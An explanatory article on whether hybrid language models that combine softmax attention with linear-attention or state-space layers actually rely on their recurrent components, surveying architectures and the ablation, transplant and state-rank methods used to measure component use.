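# Do hybrid language models use their recurrent components or bypass them in favour of attention?

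## What is a hybrid language model, and what would bypassing mean?

A hybrid language model uses both softmax attention and a recurrent component to carry information along a text. Softmax attention, the core mechanism of the Transformer, keeps a record of every earlier position and compares the current position with all of them. It is precise, but the memory and computation it needs at each position grow with the length of the text. The recurrent component can be linear attention, a state space model or a related mechanism that compresses everything so far into an array of fixed size. The memory and computation it needs at each position therefore stay constant, but it loses detail. Developers combine the two to get most of attention's precision with much less memory and computation. In late 2026, some of the largest models with downloadable weights are hybrids.

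A hybrid model may include both attention and recurrent components without depending on both after training. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, ask whether hybrids use both or one dominates "while the other is effectively bypassed". An overall benchmark score cannot answer this because it measures the model as a whole. Whether a component can be bypassed depends on how the model's components are connected.

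### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It turns each token in its input into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 24 layers.

Each layer has two main parts. The sequence mixer, or token mixer, moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes the full block as also having normalization steps and residual connections. A hybrid keeps this structure in every block but varies the mixer, using attention in some blocks and a recurrent layer in others.

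The residual connections matter most for the question of bypassing. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at one position on entry to layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the model makes its prediction from the final value.

### Two ways to carry the past forward

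In a softmax attention layer, each position $t$ produces three vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query stands for what the position needs, the key for how other positions can find it, and the value for what they get if they do. The output is a weighted average of all values up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}\, v_j$$

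where $d$ is the length of the keys. The exponential makes the weights sharp, so a key that matches the query slightly better than its rivals can take nearly all of the average. The price is that the model must store every earlier key and value (the KV cache) and compare each new query with all of them. Over a whole text, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

Linear attention removes the exponential and the normalization. In the derivation that Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, give, the query then factors out of the sum:

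$$\sum_{j \le t} (q_t^\top k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} k_j v_j^\top\Big)^{\!\top} q_t$$

The bracket no longer contains the query, so the model can keep it as a running total and throw the individual keys and values away:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state. Its size depends on the lengths of the keys and values and not on the length of the text. (Full versions first pass queries and keys through a function that imitates the exponential; the plain form above leaves it out.)

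A small example shows how linear attention can mix up stored items. Let keys be two numbers long and values single numbers. The model stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under the key (0.6, 0.8), so the state is 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16). A query of (1, 0) should return 10, but it returns 22, because the two keys overlap by 0.6 and the second item adds 0.6 × 20 = 12. Softmax attention keeps the two items apart. With a query of (10, 0), and leaving out the $\sqrt{d}$, the scores are 10 and 6, the exponential gives the first item 98% of the weight, and the output is about 10.2. In linear attention, this longer query only multiplies the wrong answer by ten.

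Keys do not interfere if they are at right angles to each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Layers run several copies of their mixer in parallel, called heads. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each head's state is one 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Each head can therefore store at most 128 keys without interference, while a text may run to a million tokens. Cerruti and colleagues call interference between keys the central failure mode that newer variants try to fix.

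Those variants change how the state updates. The delta rule first computes what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. This makes the newest entry exact but only limits the error in older ones. In the example, the state after the first item is (10, 0), which returns 6 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The rule therefore writes 14 instead of 20, and the state becomes (18.4, 11.2). A query with the second key then returns exactly 20. A query with the first key returns 18.4, which is closer to the correct 10 than the earlier 22 but still far off.

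Gating deals with stale content in a blunter way. At every token the model multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes from the token itself, so that training can shape when the state keeps its contents and when it clears them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, set the main update rules side by side. With their matrices transposed to match the formula above, and with Kimi Delta Attention added from Cerruti and colleagues, they are:

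| Mixer | Update of the state |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, \mathrm{Diag}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |

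The factors $\gamma_t$ and $\alpha_t$ control forgetting, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer writes. Mamba-2 has a forgetting factor but no delta rule. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention have both, and Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting factor for each component of the key, so part of the state can fade while the rest persists. Mamba-2 comes from the literature on state space models, which writes the update as $h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$ and the output as $y_t = Ch_t + Dx_t$. Here $\bar{B}$ corresponds to the key and $C$ to the query. The term $Dx_t$ carries the current input directly to the output without going through the state.

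Although a recurrent state is subject to interference, its memory use doesn't grow with the text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues calculate the storage per layer for the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter models. At 32,000 tokens, an attention layer in which groups of heads share their keys and values takes 128 MiB, while a Gated DeltaNet layer takes 1.05 MiB. Doubling the text increases the attention layer's storage to 256 MiB but leaves the recurrent layer's unchanged. The attention layer stores 4 KiB per token, so it takes less memory than the recurrent layer only on texts shorter than about 270 tokens. Sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, also stops growing (at 16 MiB with a window of 4,096), but it drops everything outside the window, whereas a recurrent state can in principle hold a trace of the whole text.

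### Sequential and parallel layouts

A sequential hybrid gives each layer one kind of mixer and alternates the kinds through the depth. The Qwen3.5 family repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so the 24 layers of the 0.8B model divide into 18 and 6. A parallel hybrid puts both kinds in the same layer, where they receive the same input. Falcon-H1-0.5B, from a family of parallel hybrids, has 36 blocks, each with a Mamba-2 path and an attention path whose outputs the block adds together. Leaving out the feed-forward part:

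$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_{\text{attn}}(h_l) + f_{\text{ssm}}(h_l)$$

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, call the sequential layout inter-layer and the parallel layout intra-layer, and describe the sequential one as dominant because it is practical and easy to implement. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) also finds interleaved layers more common than mixtures inside one block. Many parallel designs split the heads into two groups, each with its own mechanism, while others run every token through both mechanisms at full size and fuse the results.

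How the components can depend on each other varies with the layout. In a sequential hybrid, an attention layer halfway up the stack works on a stream to which many recurrent layers have already added, so damage to the recurrent layers can show up as a failure of attention. In a parallel hybrid, the two mixers compete more directly, because both can supply the same information at the same depth and one can outweigh the other in the sum. The mixers are still only partly separate, since the input to every block after the first contains the output of both.

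### Native and converted hybrids

A native hybrid is trained with both components from the start. Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Olmo Hybrid are all native. Olmo Hybrid, which was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeps the design of an existing model, Olmo 3, but replaces its sliding-window attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. This makes Olmo 3 a closely matched model for comparison.

A converted hybrid is made from an ordinary Transformer that has already been trained. Developers keep some of its attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes, then train the model briefly so that the new layers do what the old ones did. They usually train it by distillation, in which the altered model learns to reproduce the original's behaviour. Bae and colleagues list MambaInLlama, MOHAWK, Zebra-Llama and Jet-Nemotron as examples. Amazon has released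 a converted hybrid called *GDN-primed-HQwen3-8B-Reasoner*, made from the Transformer Qwen3-8B, with attention in half its layers and Gated DeltaNet in the other half.

Conversion saves money because it reuses a model that has already been trained. But that model's weights were trained to work with attention, and the recurrent layers are added late, with little time to become useful. Borobia and colleagues cite earlier work by Benfeghoul and colleagues, who found that converted models often bypass the linear part. Evidence from converted hybrids therefore can't be applied to hybrids trained from scratch, or the reverse, without separate tests.

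### Which current models are hybrids

Hybrids make up about a fifth of the open-weight models in Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, which sorts 101 models, the newest from August 2026, by their mixers. Fifteen contain linear attention and seven contain Mamba or similar recurrent layers. One of those seven, xLSTM 7B, has no attention, which leaves 21 hybrids. The list includes models as old as GPT-2, so the share among recent releases is higher.

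Some of the prominent hybrids released since the start of June 2026, with layer counts from Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, are:

| Model | Developer | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July | 36 Kimi Delta Attention | 12 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | Ant Group | August | 35 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 |
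| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | August | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |

All six are sequential, with roughly three to five recurrent layers for every attention layer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is among the largest open-weight models. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains that the model keeps the recurrent layers of its predecessor, Kimi K3, and changes only the attention layers. For each query, these now attend to at most 2,048 positions, which a learned indexer picks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a revised native hybrid rather than a converted one.

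Other models process long texts efficiently without a recurrent state. GLM-5.4, dated 23 November 2026, uses sparse attention throughout, although GLM-5.3-Flash from the same developer is a hybrid. Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro also rely on sparse or compressed forms of attention. The word "hybrid" can mislead, because Raschka also applies it to the attention stack of Google's Gemma 4, which mixes sliding-window and full attention and has no recurrent component.

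### Why a layer can go unused

Imagine a network in which each layer replaced its input, so that $h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l)$. A layer that output zeros would wipe out everything before it, and training would have to make every layer carry the signal. The residual stream removes that pressure. If $f_l(h_l)$ is zero, then $h_{l+1} = h_l$, and the next layer receives exactly what the idle layer received. Written out over a model of $L$ layers, the final vector is

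$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

Each layer adds its own term to this sum, so the input can still reach the output when any of those terms are missing. Borobia and colleagues rely on this when they switch off a layer of Qwen3.5 by setting its output equal to its input. The model still runs, but it may perform badly because its later layers were trained with the missing term included in the sum.

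Training minimizes the error in predicting the next token and doesn't reward a model for spreading the work over all its parts. If the attention layers learn early to supply the information needed for the prediction, training does little to make the recurrent layers supply it too, and the residual stream lets the model work without them.

A bypassed component can still produce large outputs, if they lie in directions that no later layer responds to. A recurrent layer can also remain active without serving as memory. If its forgetting factor is near zero, its state holds little beyond the current token, and the layer acts as an extra feed-forward step. The $Dx_t$ term of a state space model has the same effect even when the state is empty, because it passes the current input directly to the output. Removing such a layer would hurt the model, even though the layer carries little or no information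 from earlier tokens.

Some recent designs no longer use a plain sum. According to Kimi (2026), Kimi K3 uses a mechanism called Attention Residuals, which selectively retrieves the representations of earlier layers instead of accumulating them uniformly. Layers could still be bypassed. If anything, the learned weights on earlier layers would give training another way to reduce a layer's contribution.

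### Four things "use" can mean

A model can use its recurrent component in one sense but not in another. The table distinguishes four cases and gives invented losses for each (lower is better) with the components switched on and off.

| The recurrent component is... | Both on | Recurrent off | Attention off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inert | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| redundant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
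| needed for some functions: task A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| needed for some functions: task B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| needed for everything measured | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An inert component makes no difference under any condition, while a redundant one does work that other parts can replace. Switching off the recurrent component alone does not distinguish the two, since the loss stays at 2.0 in both cases. The difference appears only with attention off, when a redundant component still holds the loss at 3.0 and an inert one does not help. Both fit the usual meaning of bypass, that behaviour hardly depends on the component. The distinction matters in practice because deleting an inert component has no effect, while deleting a redundant one removes a backup, and anyone who studies the model's internals will find that the redundant component performs useful computation.

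A model can seem to bypass a component if it is tested only on tasks that don't need that component. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp division between tasks in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. When the models had to return a value stored earlier in the prompt, they succeeded through attention's stored keys and values but failed completely through the recurrent state. When they had to follow an earlier instruction about which language to answer in, the pattern reversed.

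The strongest case is a component that the model needs for every task measured, although this doesn't show that the model needs it for other tasks. Qwen3.5-0.8B comes close. Borobia and colleagues found that it answers 48.9% of questions correctly on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question. It scores 25.0% without its linear-attention layers and 21.4% without its attention layers, so removing either reduces it to guessing. On TruthfulQA, however, removing attention only lowered the score from 28.5% to 26.7%, because the score was already so low that it had little room to fall.

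Real models also fall between these cases. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B a long context followed by a question, and blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which information could pass from the context to the question. The model answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both routes open, 20.2% with only attention carrying the context, and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. The recurrent route therefore contributes to the model's answers but is far from sufficient on its own. Lee and colleagues also consider it underused. When they added a training objective that forced information through the recurrent state, average accuracy was 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore use its recurrent component and still get less from it than the same architecture could learn to.

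## How can researchers tell whether a component is used?

Researchers can switch a component off in a trained model, copy content into it from another prompt, measure its output, or train a second model without it. Each of these tests can make a component look more or less important than it is.

### Skipping a whole layer

The simplest intervention is to skip a layer, so that its output equals its input:

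$$h_{l+1} = h_l$$

Skipping a layer needs no training and is easy to undo, so researchers can test every layer and every group of layers. If performance holds up, the remaining layers can do the tested task without the skipped one. If performance falls, something in the layer mattered, but it may not have been the mixer. When Borobia and colleagues skipped a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, they also removed its feed-forward network. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, they removed one mixer and left the feed-forward network in place. They therefore advise against comparing how much performance fell in the two models.

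Much of the damage from disabling a layer can come from disabling its feed-forward network. *Who Asks, Who Answers* compares several ways of disabling the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, which are all Gated DeltaNet layers. It measures perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy at looking up a value in a list of eight pairs.

| First three layers | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
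| Intact | 10.6 | 100% |
| Replaced by a linear map applied to each token separately | 44.7 | 100% |
| Mixers zeroed, feed-forward networks kept | 1,059 | 0% |
| Removed entirely | about 60,000 | 0% |

Removing the feed-forward networks along with the mixers makes perplexity more than 50 times worse than zeroing the mixers alone. The linear map keeps retrieval perfect even though it cannot move information between positions. So for this task, the model needs something from its first layers other than their memory.

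### Zeroing only the mixer

In a parallel block, researchers can delete one term of the sum. Without its state space path, the block computes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_{\text{attn}}(h_l)$$

with the feed-forward part again left out of the formula. In a sequential hybrid, they can set the mixer's output to zero and keep the feed-forward network of the same layer. Any damage then comes from losing the mixer.

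Many recurrent mixers contain a short convolution as well as a recurrent state. The convolution blends each token with the few before it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who found that Mamba relies on this convolution, not its state, for induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text). Researchers who zeroed the whole mixer and saw induction fail could wrongly conclude that the model was using the state.

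One way to isolate the state is to run the same mixer with and without it. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for Mamba blocks, using the relative difference between the two outputs at position $t$:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert z_t - z_t^{\text{stateless}} \rVert}{\lVert z_t \rVert}$$

Here $z_t$ is the normal output and $z_t^{\text{stateless}}$ is the output when the block processes each position alone, with its state at zero. The average $\rho_t$ rose from 0.13 at the first position to just over 0.6 later in the prompt. The paper concludes that the recurrence carries useful information, but the measurement supports only the weaker claim that the state changes the block's output a good deal. $\rho_t$ doesn't measure whether later layers respond to that change.

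To block a route from the context to the question, Lee and colleagues cut the flow of information only at the boundary between the two segments. For the recurrent route, they reset the state where a new segment begins:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if token } t \text{ opens a new segment} \\ w_t + \mathcal{A}_t(S_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_t$ is what the new token writes, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the usual transition from the old state. For the attention route, they add $-\infty$ to the score of every key in an earlier segment, so those keys have zero weight after the exponential.

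This test disrupts the model much less than removing a component does. Every layer keeps working inside each segment, and an empty state is normal for a recurrent layer because every text starts with one. But the test doesn't fully separate the contributions of attention and recurrence. When only attention can reach the context, it reads keys and values that the recurrent layers helped build while the model was processing that context. The test therefore identifies which component carries information across the boundary, but a different component may have prepared that information.

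### Why damage can overstate use

Later layers were trained with the component's output present, so removing the component gives them input vectors unlike any in training. They may then produce large errors, which pass to the layers after them. The final damage combines the loss of the component's contribution with the disruption of everything downstream.

Perplexity can reveal that disruption. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, a few hundred thousand at most. When Borobia and colleagues removed 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B at random, perplexity averaged about 1.7 million. Missing information alone cannot make a model worse than uniform guessing, so the damaged model must have assigned high probabilities to wrong tokens.

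Zeroing a component can be misleading because zero isn't a neutral value. Suppose a component always adds 5 to some entry of the residual stream, plus an amount between −1 and 1 that depends on the text. Zeroing the component also removes the 5, which later layers rely on even though it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a related method on attention. It gives each of the $i+1$ positions that a head can see the same weight, $1/(i+1)$, so the head still averages over the text but can no longer weight some positions more than others. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its real output from another prompt. Damage that remains under mean or resample ablation is better evidence than damage from zeroing that the model used what the component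 computed from this particular text.

### Why accuracy can miss use

Removal can also understate use. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score that exceeds its closest rival's by

$$\text{margin} = -3 + 6 + 4 = 7$$

where 6 comes from attention, 4 from the recurrent component and −3 from everything else. The model answers correctly whenever the margin is positive. The last column gives the loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, if these two answers are the only candidates.

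| Attention | Recurrent component | Margin | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 7 | right | 0.001 |
| on | off | 3 | right | 0.05 |
| off | on | 1 | right | 0.31 |
| off | off | −3 | wrong | 3.05 |

Both components contribute, since removing either one lowers the margin and removing both makes the answer wrong. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither matters, because accuracy stays perfect when only one is removed. Whether removing one component changes the answer also depends on the question's difficulty. On a harder question, where everything else contributes −5 instead of −3, the model would fail without attention (margin −1) but still succeed without the recurrent component (margin 1).

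Something similar happens in real hybrids. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, removing one block of recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-9B left retrieval accuracy at 100% but cut the average margin from 23.8 to 11.6.

The example assumes that each component contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, which isn't always true in real networks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. In the example, the recurrent component might rise from 4 to 7 once attention is off, so the margin would fall only from 7 to 4 and attention would seem to contribute 3 instead of 6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation for single attention heads across model families and sizes, although it rarely makes up the whole loss. A component may therefore contribute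 a lot even if removing it causes only a small drop.

### Matched random controls

Removing 18 of 24 layers would break most models, whatever those layers contained. Researchers therefore also remove the same number of units at random, to separate the effect of which units they removed from the effect of how many. Borobia and colleagues did this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and their results show that a fair control is hard to build.

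Removing six random layers produced an average perplexity of 41,154, against 625 for removing the six attention layers. The paper treats the ratio of 66 as a sign of redundancy, but cautions that the random results vary widely. One of the five random sets accounts for nearly all of the average. It included layer 0, a recurrent layer that the model cannot do without, and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is better than the attention result. A random set of six has a one-in-four chance of including layer 0, which is never among the attention layers. A fairer control would match the position of the layers as well as their number.

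The control for the 18 recurrent layers has a different weakness, because it repeats most of the ablation it is supposed to calibrate. The model has only six attention layers, so any random set of 18 layers must include at least 12 recurrent ones.

Removing random components is a better control when the removed share is small. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) scores each channel (one number in the output vector) of a state space model by how strongly it affects the probability of the correct token, then removes the top 1%, 5% or 10%. At 5% and 10%, this reduced the models' tendency to copy from context more than removing random channels did. The random sets overlapped little with the targeted ones, and the models still worked well enough for a difference to show.

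### Floors and short prompts

If two ablations both reduce a model to guessing, researchers cannot tell from the scores which did more harm. Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 20.2% across five benchmarks without its recurrent layers and 19.9% without 18 random layers. Guessing would give roughly 20%, because four of the benchmarks are multiple choice and the fifth, a set of arithmetic problems, gives almost no credit for guesses. The scores could be similar because the kind of layer removed is irrelevant, or only because neither could fall any further. A score slightly below chance does not indicate more damage, since a broken model that always picks the same letter can score on either side of chance.

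Rescaling makes a floor visible. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for the intact model. It can't recover a ranking that the floor has erased. For that, researchers have to remove less at a time, or use a measure such as the margin or the loss, which can keep getting worse.

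The test must also use prompts that exercise the component. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were short compared with the 262,144 tokens that Qwen3.5-0.8B accepts, and that this limits what they can conclude about long contexts. The problem can be worse in converted hybrids. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which sliding-window attention covers the latest 64 tokens and linear attention covers only earlier tokens. If a multiple-choice question fits into 64 tokens, the linear component receives no input, and switching it off can't change the answer. To tell whether the model uses the linear component, researchers need prompts whose answers depend on tokens outside the window.

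### Why different metrics disagree

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens are fairly predictable from their neighbours. Suppose one token in a hundred requires the model to retrieve something from far back, and an ablation makes retrieval fail completely, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.05, and perplexity by about 5%. A retrieval test consists entirely of such tokens, so it would show a collapse. Accuracy differs from both measures because it changes only when the correct answer's score rises above or falls below that of the best alternative.

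These differences can reverse which component appears more important. Lee and colleagues ablated each one in Qwen3.5 and measured the rise in loss on two kinds of text. On questions that require recall from a document, loss rose by 5.3 without attention and by 1.5 without the recurrent layers. On ordinary text from books, it rose by 1.3 without attention and by 3.7 without the recurrent layers. Both rankings are valid, so saying that the model depends more on its recurrent layers means little without specifying a task and a metric.

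### Transplants

A transplant tests whether a component carries a particular piece of information. The researcher prepares two prompts that differ in one respect. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, both prompts list the same word pairs in the same order, and only the word in the question differs. The researcher runs the first prompt, the donor, and copies one component's output into a run on the second, the host. If the model gives the donor's answer, the copied output was enough to determine the answer.

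A transplant avoids much of the trouble with removal because the inserted content is a real output of the same component. The combination may still be unusual, since the rest of the model is still processing the host's question. A successful transplant also does not show that the model needs the component. For example, transplants redirected the answer 99% of the time in one recurrent block, even though removing that block left accuracy at 100%.

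Failed transplants are harder to interpret. The information may be spread over several layers. In the same model, copying any single layer of that block never changed the answer, but copying all three did. The researcher may also have copied at the wrong position. Transplanting the first recurrent block at the last token had no effect, even though retrieval fails without that block, because the lookup needs the block's output at the positions of the listed words.

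Copying an output also doesn't show whether the information came from the recurrent state, because the output depends on the current token too. To find out, researchers can copy only the state just before the final token and let the host process that token itself. They can then do the reverse, copying only the current input and keeping the host's state. If the answer follows the donor in the first case but not the second, the state carried the information.

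### Output norms, gates and rank

Other measures don't require changing the model. One is the size of a component's output relative to the stream it enters, $\lVert f_c(h) \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, and another is how far a whole layer shifts that stream. Borobia and colleagues compared the layer's shift with the accuracy lost when they removed a component from that layer. The correlation was 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B, so the shift accounts for about 30% and 7% of the variation in lost accuracy. They also tried the logit lens, which treats the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were final and reads a prediction from it. They detected no relation in either model between how much a component changed that prediction and how much accuracy was lost by removing it. These measures can help researchers choose which layers to test, but researchers still need to test them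 by removing components.

Many parallel designs multiply each mixer's output by a weight, or gate, before adding them. In the notation of Benfeghoul and colleagues,

$$\text{output} = a \odot \text{SWA} + b \odot \text{LA}$$

where SWA is sliding-window attention, LA is linear attention and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero suggests bypass, but only if the output it multiplies is not correspondingly large, because doubling LA and halving $b$ changes nothing. A high gate is no proof of use either. Benfeghoul and colleagues fixed both weights at one half in their own conversions, and some of the resulting models still scored as well without linear attention as with it.

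Several measures look at the recurrent state itself. A matrix has singular values, which give its strength along each of its independent directions. If a few are large and the rest tiny, the state has low rank in practice and stores little more than those few directions. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, define rank utilization as

$$u(S) = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

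where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $d$ the greatest possible number of them. It is 1 when all directions are equally strong. They propose it as a measure of memory use, and found that they could often halve the state of a trained model with only a modest rise in perplexity.

Published claims about rank are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, count the directions needed to keep 95% of the squared strength. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest. For a state with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the three definitions give:

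| Definition | Rank, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Directions for 95% of squared strength (Wan and colleagues) | 1 |
| Sum of squares over largest square (Nazari and Rusch) | 1.03 |
| Values above $\sigma_1$/10,000 (Sun and colleagues) | 4 |

The same state is nearly empty by two definitions and full by the third.

Even with one definition, rank measures how much of a state's capacity is filled, not whether the model needs what the state holds. Sun and colleagues found that the linear-attention heads in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, fall into a low-rank and a high-rank group that stay the same across texts. The low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning and many of the high-rank ones were redundant, so using rank to decide which heads to keep would have kept the wrong ones.

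Compression experiments need to be interpreted with similar care. Wan and colleagues shrank the recurrent states of Olmo Hybrid 7B and Granite 4.0 H-Small to a quarter of their size, keeping the strongest directions. Average accuracy on six question-answering and retrieval tests did not fall (60.1% before and 61.6% after in Olmo Hybrid), and they conclude that the states contain considerable redundancy. But attention in a hybrid can answer many such questions by itself, so the scores might have held up even if the smaller states had lost something. The states evidently do affect the answers, at least when the compression is crude. When Wan and colleagues shrank Olmo Hybrid's states by the same factor but deleted whole channels instead of weak directions, average accuracy fell to 45.7%, which is evidence against complete bypass.

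### Effective state-size

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, start from what a mixer does with the past and ask how large a state that behaviour requires. For a given text, most mixers act as a matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ gives the influence of input $j$ on output $i$. In softmax attention these entries are the attention weights. Everything that passes from before position $i$ to position $i$ and later goes through one block of this matrix:

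$$H_i = T_{i:,\,:i-1}, \qquad \text{effective state-size} = \operatorname{rank}(H_i)$$

The rows of $H_i$ are the outputs from $i$ onward, and the columns are the inputs before $i$. Consider two mixers that have read three numbers and will produce three more outputs:

$$H_{\text{total}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

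The first adds the sum of the three numbers to every later output. Its rank is 1 because it only has to store the sum. The second repeats the numbers in order, so it has to store all three and its rank is 3. For mixers whose matrix is the same for every text, the rank equals the smallest state size that is sufficient. In attention and gated recurrences, the matrix depends on the text, so the rank is only a lower limit on that size, and Parnichkun and colleagues treat it as a proxy for memory use.

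In practice, singular values are almost never exactly zero, so the measure has two versions. The tolerance version counts the singular values of $H_i$ above a chosen threshold. The entropy version needs no threshold; it turns the singular values into proportions $p_m$ that sum to 1 and computes $\exp(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m)$. Because it ignores the absolute size of the singular values, it can give a high value for a nearly dead layer. If there are four singular values, all equal to 0.0001, the entropy version returns 4, although the layer transmits almost nothing. The tolerance version with a threshold of 0.001 returns 0.

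Parnichkun and colleagues compare the effective state-size with the size that the architecture makes available. They trained small networks to memorize between 8 and 128 key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. Effective state-size per pair predicted accuracy better than available size per pair did. Their networks failed in two distinct ways:

- In *state saturation*, the effective size comes close to the available size. The state is full, and only a larger one would help.
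- In *state collapse*, the state has room, but its effective size fails to grow during training. A larger state would not help, though different training might.

Collapse is the failure most like bypass. It appeared at 128 pairs in two kinds of linear attention with learned forgetting factors, but not in plain linear attention, which has no forgetting factor. When training pushed the factors towards less forgetting, accuracy rose above that of plain linear attention.

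*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) describes another failure, in which the state is too large for the training texts. Mamba-2 can then predict well without learning to forget, but its behaviour changes sharply once a text exceeds the training length. Any measurement on shorter texts would miss this change.

Effective state-size has been measured in hybrids, but it may not reveal whether they bypass their recurrent layers. Parnichkun and colleagues trained all 16 arrangements of four mixers, each either gated linear attention or softmax attention, on a recall task with 512 pairs. Accuracy correlated best with the highest effective state-size among the attention layers. The linear layers' values varied between models but were unrelated to accuracy. They suggest that attention, whose memory has no fixed limit, largely determines the total, and that the size of the linear layers' memory may not capture their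 role. These were tiny networks trained on a single synthetic task, and larger language models may differ. For now, a low value in a hybrid's recurrent layer is a reason to run an ablation but is not evidence of bypass on its own.

### Retraining without the component

Training a second model without the component avoids unfamiliar inputs, because every layer learns in its absence. But other parts of the new model can learn to do what the component did, so a good result shows that the *architecture* can work without it. The original model may still depend on it heavily. Borobia and colleagues likewise note that their ablations measure what a finished model loses, and that a smaller model with further training might do much better.

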